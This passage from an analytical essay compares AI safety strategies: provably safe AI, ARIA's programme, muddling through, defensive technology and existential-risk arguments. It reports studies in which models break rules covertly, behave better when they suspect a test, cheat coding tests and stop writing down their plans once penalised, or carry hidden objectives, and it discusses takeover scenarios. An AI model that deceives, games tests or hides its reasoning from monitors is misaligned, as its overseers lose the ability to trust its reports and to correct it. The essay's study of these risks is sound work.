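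Each part comes in weaker and stronger versions. A world model might be a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, or causal models that experts have fully audited. A specification might cover a limited property that somebody can write by hand, such as a car keeping its distance from other cars. The strongest specification would encode everything humans might want in every context.

One of the easier applications they suggest is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. In a simplified version, the machine receives an order as a string of the letters A, C, G and T, which stand for the building blocks of DNA. Its software compares every stretch of 50 letters with a list of forbidden stretches. If it finds a match, it rejects the order. Otherwise, it passes the string to a chemical unit that builds the DNA.

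The specification is that finished DNA never contains a stretch on the list. There are 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible stretches of 50 letters, so nobody could test the software on them all. But it is possible to prove from the program's logic that the software never sends a listed stretch to the chemical unit, whatever the order. The machine then meets its specification if the chemical unit builds exactly the string it receives and nothing else can operate it, which are facts about the world that a proof about the software cannot establish.

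The proof covers the software, but the claim about the chemical unit is part of the world model and could be false. A worn part might add a wrong letter, or someone might open the case and bypass the software. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that people have hacked formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware. They propose adding proofs for the chips and sensors, and having the machine erase its own keys if anyone tampers with it. These measures narrow the remaining assumptions but don't remove them.

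The list is a separate weakness, because the proof takes it as given. If a pathogen is missing from the list, the machine will make it and still meet its specification. A broader rule, such as "never make anything dangerous to people", would close the gap in principle, but the specification would then have to define danger, and the world model would have to include the human body. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, since that depends on facts about human cells that people have to learn by observation.

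They also give a simple formula for how an imperfect world model weakens a proof. If the model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose ε is one in a million per order and the synthesiser fills 100 orders a day. The guarantee is then about 96% after one year and 37% after 27 years, although the proof itself remains valid. A constant yearly risk compounds in the same way. The formula gives only a lower limit, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to an accident, but people would have to keep improving the model to keep the guarantee strong for centuries.

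### Objections and replies

Dalrymple and colleagues raise several objections to their own approach. The most basic is that the world is too complicated for anyone to model accurately enough. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model leads to a weak guarantee rather than a false one. They add that an AI could carry out a complicated plan to take control only if the world were predictable enough to plan in, and then people could model it accurately too. They also point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and theirs at least makes them explicit.

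The reply about uncertainty is good but incomplete, because a model can also be wrong in ways its makers didn't think to be uncertain about. The argument from dangerous plans is weaker. An AI planning harm needs only one route that works and can choose a predictable one, while a verifier has to rule out every route, including those through parts of the world that nobody understands well. The last reply is right that testing also depends on assumptions, but people who rely on testing don't usually promise a guarantee.

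Human behaviour is especially hard to model. The authors doubt that a model of people could be both accurate and understandable, and suggest that the verifier needn't predict what people will do. For a self-driving car, the model could allow a pedestrian either to wait or to step into the road, and the verifier would check that the car is safe in both cases. This is sound, but it can make systems less useful. If the model allows for everything people might do, a car may have to crawl past every pedestrian to pass verification, and an AI adviser may have to keep quiet.

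The specification is another difficulty. "Harm" has no agreed formal definition, and a measurable substitute tends to fail when a powerful system optimises for it (Goodhart's law). Learning the specification from human behaviour doesn't reliably solve this, because even unlimited data often fits several accounts of what people want. The paper replies that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of their goals. It expects AI to help by suggesting specifications and finding cases where two of them disagree. It also argues that some specifications can be deliberately over-cautious, forbidding some harmless things to be sure of excluding the harmful ones. These replies are most convincing for a machine with a narrow job, and much less so for a general-purpose superintelligence, which is the case that matters most in Arnold's argument.

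Producing proofs is also slow and expensive, even for ordinary software. One reply is that proofs are hard to find but easy to check, and a checker can be written in a few hundred lines of code. People could therefore let an AI they don't trust search for the proof, and trust only the checker. The AI could work in isolation, with access to mathematics and computer science but no way to act on the outside world.

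A perfect technical solution would still fail if only some developers used it. The paper acknowledges this, and argues that above a certain level of risk, developers should have to prove that their systems are safe. That requires one or more governments with the power to stop developers who can't.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been trying to put these ideas into practice. As the programme's first director, Dalrymple (2024) set out the original plan in *Safeguarded AI*. The plan centred on a "gatekeeper", a set of AI tools that would help experts write world models and specifications, train a system to be easy to verify, and search for the proof. A simple checker would then have to accept the proof before anybody deployed the system. One sample specification limited to 1 in 10,000 the probability that the AI harms someone who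 would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

Dalrymple designed each of the programme's three parts to answer a different objection: that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, that a provably safe system would be too expensive to compete, and that businesses would buy ordinary AI anyway. ARIA planned to answer these objections with working demonstrations in areas such as balancing an electricity grid or managing a supply chain.

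The larger hope was that powerful players would agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with such guarantees. Dalrymple built a simplified game-theoretic model of that decision. In the model, the players could settle on an agreement that none of them wanted to break if the path to a safe world took less than about 15 years and the restricted AI yielded more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime. The gatekeeper was therefore meant to make an agreement attractive to those who already had power, without giving anyone new power over the rest.

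ARIA changed its plans before it could test this. Its *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) invited teams to apply by 1 October 2025 for machine-learning work running through 2026 and 2027. ARIA then abandoned the selection. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an ARIA interview from that November, Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that ordinary AI development would soon supply many of the abilities he had meant to pay for, and that ARIA would probably have chosen no team.

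Nora Ammann later succeeded him as director. Her revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, moves the £18 million for machine learning to tools for modelling and verification. She also judged that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, and turned the programme towards making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. According to the programme's web page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA dropped a planned call for demonstrations in physical systems because events had falsified the hypothesis that dangerous dual-use AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper can't protect anyone from openly available AI that users run without it.

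The programme has £59 million in all and is due to finish at the end of 2027. ARIA has committed £22 million to eight projects that will test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware. Some of the earlier work on physical systems has also continued. One team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains.

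There are good reasons to expect something useful from the new direction. As Ammann notes, an earlier American military research programme produced formally verified software that withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter that carries a crew. The effort needed for the proofs grew too fast with the size of the system, but AI may change that. ARIA says it still believes in the original vision, and nothing in the change of plan casts doubt on the mathematics. But the forecasts around it, about how fast AI would improve, who would have access to it and whether governments would agree in time, failed within two years.

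### Where the trial and error goes

None of these proposals does without trial and error, but they put it in different places.

Yudkowsky expected the programmers to code and tinker with their starting procedure for years, and said he would trust no design until he saw that it worked. They had to aim for perfection but didn't have to achieve it, because the AI, once running, would look for errors itself and change the rules if it predicted that people would later be horrified by them. So there is muddling before the switch-on and a kind of simulated muddling after it. But the AI's way of recognising objections has to be right when it is switched on. Humanity's extrapolated volition can correct a mistake the programmers make about chimpanzees, for example, but if the mistake is in how the AI recognises objections, none will reach it.

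A singleton could muddle through indefinitely. A world republic, for example, might set a tax on copying minds, find that it was too low and raise it, much as Lindblom's official would. But it couldn't experiment with being a singleton, since a version that went badly wrong might never allow a second attempt. Somebody would have to settle its constitution first, and Bostrom's account doesn't provide one.

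Guaranteed safe AI still involves muddling through, openly, in developing the specification and the world model. In Dalrymple's original plan, people and AI write both piece by piece, and human reviewers check every change, as programmers do with shared code. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, so people will need to audit those. Her plan includes tools for revising them as people learn more, monitors to detect signs that the world no longer matches the model, and ways for the people affected to deliberate about which risks are acceptable.

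A specification that encodes everything humans might want would be the purest form of what Lindblom called the root method, and he would have called it futile. A rule that a DNA synthesiser must not make smallpox is a step in his branch method. People can agree on it without agreeing about anything else, and can add other prohibitions next year. But such a rule binds only the machines whose owners adopt it. A long-term safeguard would need someone with the authority to impose the rule on the others and keep extending it as new kinds of machine appear.

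## What speaks for correcting errors as they appear?

Yudkowsky's programmers, the founders of a singleton and the people who write a safety specification must all get something important right before they can see its effects. The case for muddling through starts from how often people get such things wrong and what they need to discover their mistakes.

### Popper on large plans

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the classic version of the argument in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) and *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He compared two kinds of reformer. A utopian engineer decides what the ideal society looks like and rebuilds the existing one to match. A piecemeal engineer looks for the most urgent evil, such as mass unemployment, and alters a single institution to reduce it. Popper thought people could agree on existing evils much more easily than on an ideal.

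Popper's main argument was about learning. If a government changes ten policies in one year and unemployment rises, any of the ten could be responsible, alone or in combination with others, which leaves 1,023 possible explanations. A government that changes one policy a year needs ten years to make the same changes, but it can compare each year with the one before. Other events will blur the comparison, but the government still has a chance of finding and reversing the change that did the damage. Popper concluded that large plans lead to large mistakes from which people learn very little. He also expected utopian engineers to end up improvising, because side effects would force them to keep patching their plan.

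Some changes only work all at once. Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in a single night in September 1967, and a gradual switch would have killed people. Popper didn't restrict his method to small problems, but he thought the size of reform people could manage depended on their experience with earlier ones. By that standard, a world order run by a superintelligence is a very bad candidate for being introduced all at once, because nobody has tried a smaller version.

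### Knowledge comes late, and so does control

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes a dilemma. Early on, a government can easily change or stop a technology, but nobody knows what harm it will do. Later the harm is plain, but by then people, firms and cities have adapted to the technology and resist any change. When there were only a few thousand cars, for example, a government could have imposed almost any rule on them, but it had no reason to think about smog.

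This is a problem for both sides of the AI debate, because people who design safeguards in advance know too little, and by the time errors appear, people can do too little about them. Collingridge's own answer was closer to muddling through. He recommended choosing technologies and policies that stay easy to change, so that people still have some control when they learn more. That takes some forethought, since somebody has to build in the flexibility before knowing what it will be for.

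*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, compares Collingridge's dilemma with several decades of experience and finds it real but less severe than he feared. A new technology can pose familiar dangers. A new engine, for example, still burns fuel, and chemists already know what the fumes do. Regulators usually act late in such cases, after millions of polluting vehicles are on the road, but they do catch up.

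Nuclear power was Collingridge's clearest example of an uncontrollable technology, but the article counts it as a success. By its figures, the 1979 Three Mile Island accident will cause no deaths, while Chernobyl killed about 35 people soon after the accident and will kill about 4,000 more through cancer. By comparison, coal-fired power stations in the United States killed about 13,200 people in 2010. The article attributes nuclear power's record to overlapping safety systems, a small number of competent operators, and a habit of learning from minor failures.

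The article also lists kinds of risk that governments have handled badly, including risks that work through newly discovered mechanisms, risks that depend on how people react to a technology, and capabilities that are "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined". AI resembles all of these more than it resembles a reactor. Even when governments succeeded, they needed an environment that could absorb years of damage without collapsing.

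The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky was more hostile to planning for danger. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he contrasted anticipation, predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, the capacity to cope with and recover from dangers nobody predicted. He complained that regulators increasingly demanded trials without errors. He argued that safety and danger often come from the same source, so banning something dangerous can also remove the safety it provides. His example was jogging, which raises the risk of a heart attack during the run and lowers it for the rest of the week.

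Whether prevention or resilience works better depends on how well people can predict the danger. Suppose a city faces 100 equally likely and equally harmful dangers, and exactly one of them will strike. The city can afford either to prevent ten of them or to build hospitals, reserves and emergency services that halve the damage from any of them. Prevention reduces the expected damage by 10%, and resilience reduces it by 50%. But if experts can choose ten dangers that include the real one 60% of the time, prevention is better. Wildavsky favoured prevention where people could predict a danger well and knew what to do about it, but he thought such cases were rare. His preference for resilience also assumes that enough of the city survives to rebuild.

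### A plan for the steam engine

In the discussion of *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, a commenter considered what an observer could have predicted in 1712, when the first industrial steam engine had just begun pumping water out of an English coal mine. He wrote that the observer might have foreseen engines in mills, ships and trains, but not electricity, aircraft, nuclear weapons or Twitter's effect on American democracy. He thought any detailed plan for getting from the engine to a permanently good future would certainly have failed, and that if the planners had managed to do anything drastic, they would probably have made things much worse.

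An observer in 1712 could have foreseen some of the harm from engines. John Evelyn had published a pamphlet against London's coal smoke in 1661, so anyone who expected engines everywhere could also have expected smoke everywhere. The UCLA article describes this sort of familiar danger as manageable. But Evelyn's readers had no way to predict from the smoke that the planet would warm, which turned out to matter more.

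The comparison is weaker on timing. More than a century passed between that first engine and the first public steam railway, so people had generations to respond to each surprise. The history of steam is therefore good evidence that long-range plans fail, but much weaker evidence that people would correct errors in time if a technology moved a hundred times faster.

Arnold agreed with the commenter about the limits of foresight and added three examples, writing that such cases "should put the fear of god in you". The first was communism, and the second was the cotton gin, which he described as an attempt to make slavery less bad that produced far more of it. It's doubtful that its inventor, Eli Whitney, had that motive, but the number of enslaved people in the United States did rise from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860. Arnold's third example was environmentalists who caused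 a lot of environmental damage by getting nuclear power banned.

But he still thought people could reason about what properties a safeguard would need. His requirements that it be lasting, wise and early rule out some plans, though they don't amount to a design. They rule out a crude filter that destroys every unfamiliar kind of mind. They also rule out waiting until the harm is obvious, if the harm consists of the wrong minds taking over.

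This seems right, but only in part. An engineer can know that a bridge must carry forty tonnes without knowing how to build it, and knowing the load takes much less foresight than producing a finished design. But Arnold's requirements depend on his premises about selection, which are also forecasts. Someone who doubts that grabby minds will appear, or thinks they might be stopped, has no reason to accept his deadline.

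### Who would hold the power?

Better forecasting wouldn't resolve the commenter's fear of who would hold such power. Even if people knew exactly what a good safeguard required, someone would have to run it, and he called those in a position to take that power today "extraordinarily cruel and unenlightened". Arnold had said he couldn't tell whether AIs that replaced humanity would have any moral value. The commenter replied that he couldn't tell whether an authoritarian future would have any either, and that its value might be hugely negative.

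Popper argued that rulers who try to rebuild a whole society have trouble learning from their mistakes. Such a plan takes decades, and people will object along the way. Rulers who want to finish it have to ignore or silence those people, and then they no longer hear that the plan is failing. Popper wanted political philosophers to ask how institutions could limit the damage done by bad rulers, and he thought they had spent too long asking who should rule.

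Another commenter doubted that people could trust even a benevolent singleton, asking how they could guarantee any bargain after permanently giving away all their power. Arnold answered that this was why nobody should build one without vastly more knowledge than people have now, perhaps after finding ways to raise human intelligence. More knowledge would help with design errors, but it wouldn't settle who decides when people know enough.

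But even without a long-term plan, a company or state that gets far ahead in AI might gain the same control without anybody having agreed to it. One participant in the discussion thought that if many people commanded obedient superintelligences, they could survive only under an enforceable agreement that stopped anyone from secretly building weapons or improving their AI. He didn't know whether such an agreement was possible. People who prefer muddling through therefore need their own protection against concentrated power, and two current programmes try to provide it.

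### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out the first in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything, but slowly. They consider superintelligence, as usually described, an incoherent idea, and they reject fast takeoff. Like the commenter, they appeal to the Industrial Revolution. They write that at its start, preparing for an industrial world would have been useful, but trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile.

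"AI as Normal Technology" separates three processes that people often run together. Researchers invent new methods, companies turn the methods into products, and organisations change how they work to use the products. Each process has its own speed limit, and the last is usually the slowest. Electric generators had little visible effect on productivity for almost 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. Caution slows adoption further where errors are dangerous. A tool for predicting sepsis, which used as an input whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, looked accurate in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals began using it.

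They therefore oppose what they call nonproliferation, which means restricting who can build or obtain powerful AI through measures such as licences or bans on open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download). The knowledge needed to build AI is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so a government would need increasingly harsh methods to keep powerful AI scarce. If many products depended on a few permitted models, a single flaw could affect all of them. Once a model leaked, a society that had relied on scarcity would have no other defence.

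Narayanan and Kapoor would put defences where attacks arrive. An AI asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether it will be used for marketing or fraud, but a mail filter can spot a suspicious pattern across thousands of messages, and a browser can block the website behind the link. They also want early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more research on how criminals use AI, all of which would help however AI develops. They favour competition and open models too, though they admit that these could make a superintelligence harder to control, and they advise governments to stay ready to change course.

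*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 sequel, narrows the claim about speed. Slow adoption explains why AI should transform the economy gradually, but it doesn't protect against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company first. Safety from misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. Kapoor and Narayanan expect defenders to do well in the long run, as they did when automatic tools for finding software flaws became freely available, but concede that AI may upset the balance for a time and that schools, hospitals and power grids are badly defended.

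This creates a difficulty that they don't fully resolve. If organisations take decades to adopt new technology, hospitals will also be slow to adopt new defences, while attackers can move at once. They reply that restriction gains little time, since open models trail the best closed ones by only months. They are open to testing models before release if it gives defenders a head start. They also admit that resilience requires many government bodies to work together competently, and that the United States has not yet taken concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support.

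The programme rests on the assumption that AI will change society over decades. Some evidence from 2026 supports it. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) accepted that the effect on jobs had been slow so far. As Kapoor and Narayanan summarise his case, economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment was rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. Thompson still thought the risks were abnormal and wanted the government to be able to keep dangerous products off the market.

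Evidence from inside the AI companies, however, suggests that change can be fast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that the company's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. The figure is self-reported, and a company that makes coding tools is exceptionally well placed to adopt them, but it shows that an organisation can change how it works in little more than a year. In *Import AI 458*, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark (2026) expected an AI capable of developing its own successor within two years, and possibly sooner.

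O'Reilly quotes Narayanan as saying that even recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, would be no exception to slow diffusion. Narayanan's 2025 essay with Kapoor also claimed that the argument holds however fast the methods improve. But *What will be left for us to work on?*, a lecture outline from July (Narayanan, 2026), describes the framework as correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". Employment figures can't show whether a discontinuity is coming, because they would look much the same until it arrived.

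*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on LessWrong, makes a similar complaint. It accepts that the effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. It suggests many of the policies may be right for the opposite reason. If AI is abnormal and adversaries are racing to use it for attack, slowing down one's own defences would be especially dangerous.

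### Buterin's defensive technologies

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, takes AI catastrophe more seriously than Narayanan and Kapoor do and still wants to avoid a central guardian. He calls his programme d/acc, for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He wants people to speed up technologies that are better for protection than for attack and that work without a central authority. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, argues that easier defence reduces a society's need for a protector, whereas a society where attack is easy faces constant danger until somebody sets himself up as its protector and stays in power permanently. He adds that central authorities are often the source of the risk, and expects that if a superintelligence causes a disaster, a military will probably be responsible. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of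 their analysis.

Buterin's most detailed example is an engineered pandemic. He suggests that cleaner indoor air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, rapid testing and quarantine by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to immune systems by a factor of 1.5, which together make an 18-fold reduction. One person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so the figure would fall to between 0.7 and 1, and outbreaks would die out. But his range for the combined effect is 10 to 20, and at the lower end measles would still spread. His figures are rough guesses, but none of the measures requires anyone to know beforehand which disease is coming, which makes them examples of what Wildavsky calls resilience.

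In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) applies the idea to a well-known scenario in which a superintelligence kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. He objects that one AI gains enormous powers in the scenario while everybody else's defences stay roughly where they are today. If the strongest AI can cover forests with factories by then, the second strongest can fit buildings with sensors and air filters. Software developers could use AI to find their own bugs before release, and personal AIs could warn people about manipulation. The defences wouldn't have to be perfect, because a good chance that an attack would partly fail might deter it.

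Buterin lists three conditions for this to work. Local authorities that the hostile AI doesn't control must run physical security, the AI must be unable to hack all their defences at once, and it must not dominate public information so thoroughly that nobody wants to resist. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, another LessWrong reply, questions the first condition. In the scenario, all the best AIs belong to one coalition, and they could design the defences badly. Buterin's picture requires several powerful AIs that are truly independent of one another.

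So his programme depends both on how much time there is and on no developer getting far ahead of the rest. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. If open models are only months behind the best ones, as Kapoor and Narayanan report, defenders can get comparable tools fairly soon. But a lead of a few months is a bigger advantage when progress is faster. When Buterin wrote in July 2025, the length of tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling about every seven months. Anthropic put the figure at roughly four months in June 2026. A developer six months ahead has a system that can handle tasks 1.8 times as long as its rival's at the older rate, and 2.8 times as long at the newer one.

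Defensive software may be able to keep pace. According to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future*, Buterin argued in May 2026 that AI-assisted formal verification could become the best defence against serious flaws. ARIA made a similar bet that month. Air filters would take longer because people have to install them in millions of buildings. Two years would not be nearly enough unless AI also sped up construction.

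Buterin found this the most convincing criticism of his programme. He accepted that building good things might be enough if strong AI were fifty years away, but not if it were a few years away, when people might also have to slow down the dangerous things. He would begin with legal liability, including for the owners of poorly secured equipment that an AI takes over. If that wasn't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years. Each large AI chip would stop working unless it received new weekly signatures from three international bodies. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so no army could exempt itself.

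He calls both measures stopgaps, because whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. The pause is meant to buy time for better defences, so it is a tool for muddling through. But the chips would have to be in place before anyone saw the warning signs. Governments would also have to agree on who signs, and when to refuse, while they still disagreed about whether the danger was real.

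## When does correcting errors stop working?

Buterin's emergency brake shows that even a programme built on reacting requires some work in advance. The Israeli political scientist Yehezkel Dror raised a similar difficulty for Lindblom in *Muddling Through: "Science" or Inertia?* (1964). He argued that small steps are enough only in fairly stable conditions. Present policy has to be broadly satisfactory, or small changes won't improve it enough. The problems and the means of dealing with them also have to stay much the same from year to year, or officials can't rely on past experience. Dror's example of changing means was military technology, where step-by-step adjustment had often left armies well prepared for the previous war. He feared that officials would use Lindblom's article as a scientific excuse for inertia.

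AI quickly changes both the problems and the means of dealing with them, so it fits Dror's requirements badly. But Dror was mainly asking whether small steps can achieve enough. A government may face an entirely new problem and still recover from each mistake it makes. Recovery requires four conditions: people can see the error, they survive it in a fit state to respond, they can reverse or at least stop it in the time available, and somebody with the power to do so wants to.

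Lindblom's example of inflation policy usually meets all four. Statistical offices publish prices every month, the government can survive a bad year, a central bank can normally bring prices under control within a few years, and voters punish governments that don't try. Many errors with AI meet them too. If an AI system recommends the wrong doses in a hospital, patients may die, but doctors can notice the pattern and switch the system off the same day. It is therefore more useful to ask which kinds of AI error allow correction than whether AI in general does, and each argument below concerns a kind that may not.

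### Errors that nobody survives

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or to permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He argued that people can't manage such risks by trial and error. Humans learned to cope with predators, poisonous food, car accidents and epidemics because some people suffered them and others learned from it, but extinction would leave no one to learn. He called instead for foresight and a willingness to make sacrifices for prevention before the danger is proven.

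In ordinary engineering, builders can usually limit in advance how much harm a failure could do. Collman, Rogero and Brewer (2025), in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, point out that bridge builders know from the start that a collapse may kill many people but won't kill a billion. Leading AI developers talk about failures as extreme as human extinction, and experts disagree heavily about them, so a developer can't put a sensible limit on the harm the next failed step might do.

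Bostrom is logically right that an existential catastrophe can't be one of the trials in trial and error, but people might still learn enough from smaller failures to avoid one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares deny this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both work, sets out the reasoning in *The Problem* (2025).

Developers get today's AI systems to behave by failing, adjusting and trying again. While a system is too weak to take control of anything important, its failures are survivable, and it has little to gain from rebelling. Once it is strong enough to succeed, it has a reason to rebel if its aims are wrong, and a failure may leave nobody able to try again. The move from weak to strong therefore changes what developers wanted to test. MIRI compares this to deciding whether to give somebody great power after watching them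 play a board game in which they know you are watching. The developers have to succeed on the "first critical try", with methods they could practise only on systems too weak to take control.

Space engineers face a milder version of this problem. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one team's software reported thrust in imperial units and another's expected metric ones. Nobody could go to Mars to repair it. But NASA sent more probes, and it had a very good theory of how spacecraft move. MIRI thinks AI researchers have no comparable theory of how a system's behaviour in training relates to its behaviour when it has real power.

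People more hopeful than MIRI also expect a change at this point. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei thinks alignment problems are particularly likely when AI goes from less powerful than humans to more powerful, because it can then take many more actions, including deception.

Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment research on language models at OpenAI, agreed in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejected the claim that they can learn little from earlier failures. Researchers can deliberately produce small versions of the failures they fear and see which methods detect or remove them. But he thought nothing forces anyone to do this well. A bridge that falls down has to be fixed before traffic can cross, whereas a company can build a dangerous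 system without solving a problem that hasn't hurt anybody yet. He concluded that this lack of pressure makes the institutional problem vastly harder but has much less effect on the scientific one.

How much we can learn from the small versions is partly an empirical question, and a 2025 finding partly supports both sides. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained two OpenAI models to reason about rules against deception before acting. In tests designed to tempt them, the rate of covert rule-breaking fell from 13% to 0.4% in one model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the other. This is the kind of progress Christiano expects. But the trained models also remarked more often that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness lowered the rate. Part of the improvement may therefore be due to the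 models behaving better because they think they are being tested, as in MIRI's board game.

Researchers can keep checking whether a method that worked on one generation of models also works on the next, but they can't check in advance whether it will carry over from systems that couldn't take over to systems that could. That uncertainty doesn't show that the method will fail. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to the book, grants that AI takeover is plausible but rejects the claim that it is more than 98% likely. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at upward of 90% unless governments step in aggressively, mainly because it thinks most goals an AI might have would be fatal, much as most lottery tickets lose. That argument would be decisive if training picked goals at random, but MIRI's own comparison with evolution suggests something less extreme.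 Evolution gave humans a taste for sugar and fat that once tracked good nutrition and stopped tracking it when people invented junk food. An AI might likewise end up with goals related to the intended ones. It is unclear whether humans would survive the difference, which is a reason for alarm but not enough to support a 90% estimate.

### Staying inside the safe range

In his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) suggests a way for AI developers to keep learning by trial and error without making a fatal mistake. Each developer has a *capability frontier*, the most powerful AI it has built or deployed, and a *safety range*, which runs up to the most powerful AI it could build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range.

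He compares this with exploring a dark cave where some surfaces are covered in slime that releases poison gas when touched. The explorers have a lamp that melts the slime harmlessly and a weak torch for finding it. The lamp represents safety research, which makes more of the cave passable, and the torch represents risk evaluation. The explorers also need the patience to stand still until they have cleared the next patch, which he calls capability restraint.

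This is muddling through with a rule about when to stop, and it answers Bostrom's objection as long as people follow the rule, which they may not. A careful developer can still lose if a careless one doesn't stop. If ten developers each have an independent 95% chance of staying inside their range in a given year, the chance that all ten do is only about 60%. MIRI also doubts that anyone will be able to tell where the point of no return is before passing it. Carlsmith doesn't claim that his rule makes success likely. He finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the problem is extremely hard, and wants plans that would still help in that case.

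### Errors that nobody sees

Survivable errors can still accumulate if people don't notice them. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* gives the example of a software executive who rewards employees for reducing the number of error messages. The employees will fix some of the faults, but the rest will be harder to find without the messages that revealed them.

The post argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same effect. In this method, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to earn higher ratings. Raters can mark down only the faults they see. A model that learns to avoid those faults may score the same as one that learns to hide them, so the faults that remain are the ones least likely to show warning signs.

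In the 2025 paper *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, OpenAI researchers Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had one model read the written reasoning of another that was learning to code. The learner sometimes cheated by making the tests pass without solving the task, and it often wrote down its plan to do so. The monitor caught 95% of the systematic cheats when it could read the reasoning, and 60% when it saw only the actions. The researchers then penalised the learner for reasoning about cheating. When this pressure was strong enough, the learner kept cheating but stopped writing down its plan.

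People can keep an error visible by not training the system on the output of the tool that detects it. They can also look inside the system. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit the known biases of an automatic rater, for instance by putting chocolate into unsuitable recipes, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. So people with enough access can discover misalignment planted in a present-day model. But the teams knew there was something to find, and the model wasn't trying to outwit them.

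### When every step looks acceptable

People can also miss an error in plain view because no single step looks like one. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes this argument. It was written by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, including Nora Ammann, who is now the director of ARIA's programme. The paper starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people. Elections and consumer choice matter, but so do firms' need for workers and governments' need for taxpayers. AI that can take over these roles weakens that dependence, even if every AI system does what its owner asks.

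Competition pushes one firm after another to replace staff with cheaper AI. As they do, wages make up a smaller share of total income, and households a smaller share of total spending. Supplying other automated firms gradually becomes more profitable, so consumer boycotts threaten firms less.

Culture has depended on human minds to create and pass on stories and ideas, so an idea that ruins the lives of those who hold it tends to lose the people who would spread it. When AI systems write most of what people read and provide a growing share of their company, ideas can spread because they suit the systems or hold people's attention, and harming people does much less to slow them down. This can happen without anyone intending it, since a person who prefers talking to an AI companion tonight has no reason to think they are changing the culture.

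A state that needs its people's taxes and labour has to bargain with them. As oil-rich countries already show, that bargain can weaken when the government gets its money elsewhere. If AI companies pay most of the taxes, and AI systems staff the offices and the army, the government loses little by ignoring a strike or a protest. Rulers may then no longer have reason to respect voting laws, even if the laws themselves stay the same.

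These changes also weaken the usual remedies. Workers who lose bargaining power normally turn to the state for protection, but the state now depends on the companies that replaced them. Voters might object, but they form their opinions in a culture that AI largely produces. If people hand over a tenth of their remaining decisions each year, they make fewer than half of their original decisions after seven years and fewer than a tenth after twenty-two, even though each year's transfer is smaller than the last.

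I think people with capable, honest AI advisers could notice the error, because they could ask where all this is heading. Statisticians can also measure the share of income that goes to wages, and governments can see where their taxes come from. Noticing the error does much less to stop the competition that drives it, because a firm or country that understands the trend perfectly still falls behind if it alone holds back. People might also keep their influence by owning the machines, but their property is only as secure as the state that protects it, and that state needs them less each year.

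Steady employment figures can't rule out either this or a discontinuity. Better evidence against the argument would be an industry in which AI did nearly all the work for years while people kept setting its direction and occasionally overruled it at real cost to profits.

### Errors that outrun the response

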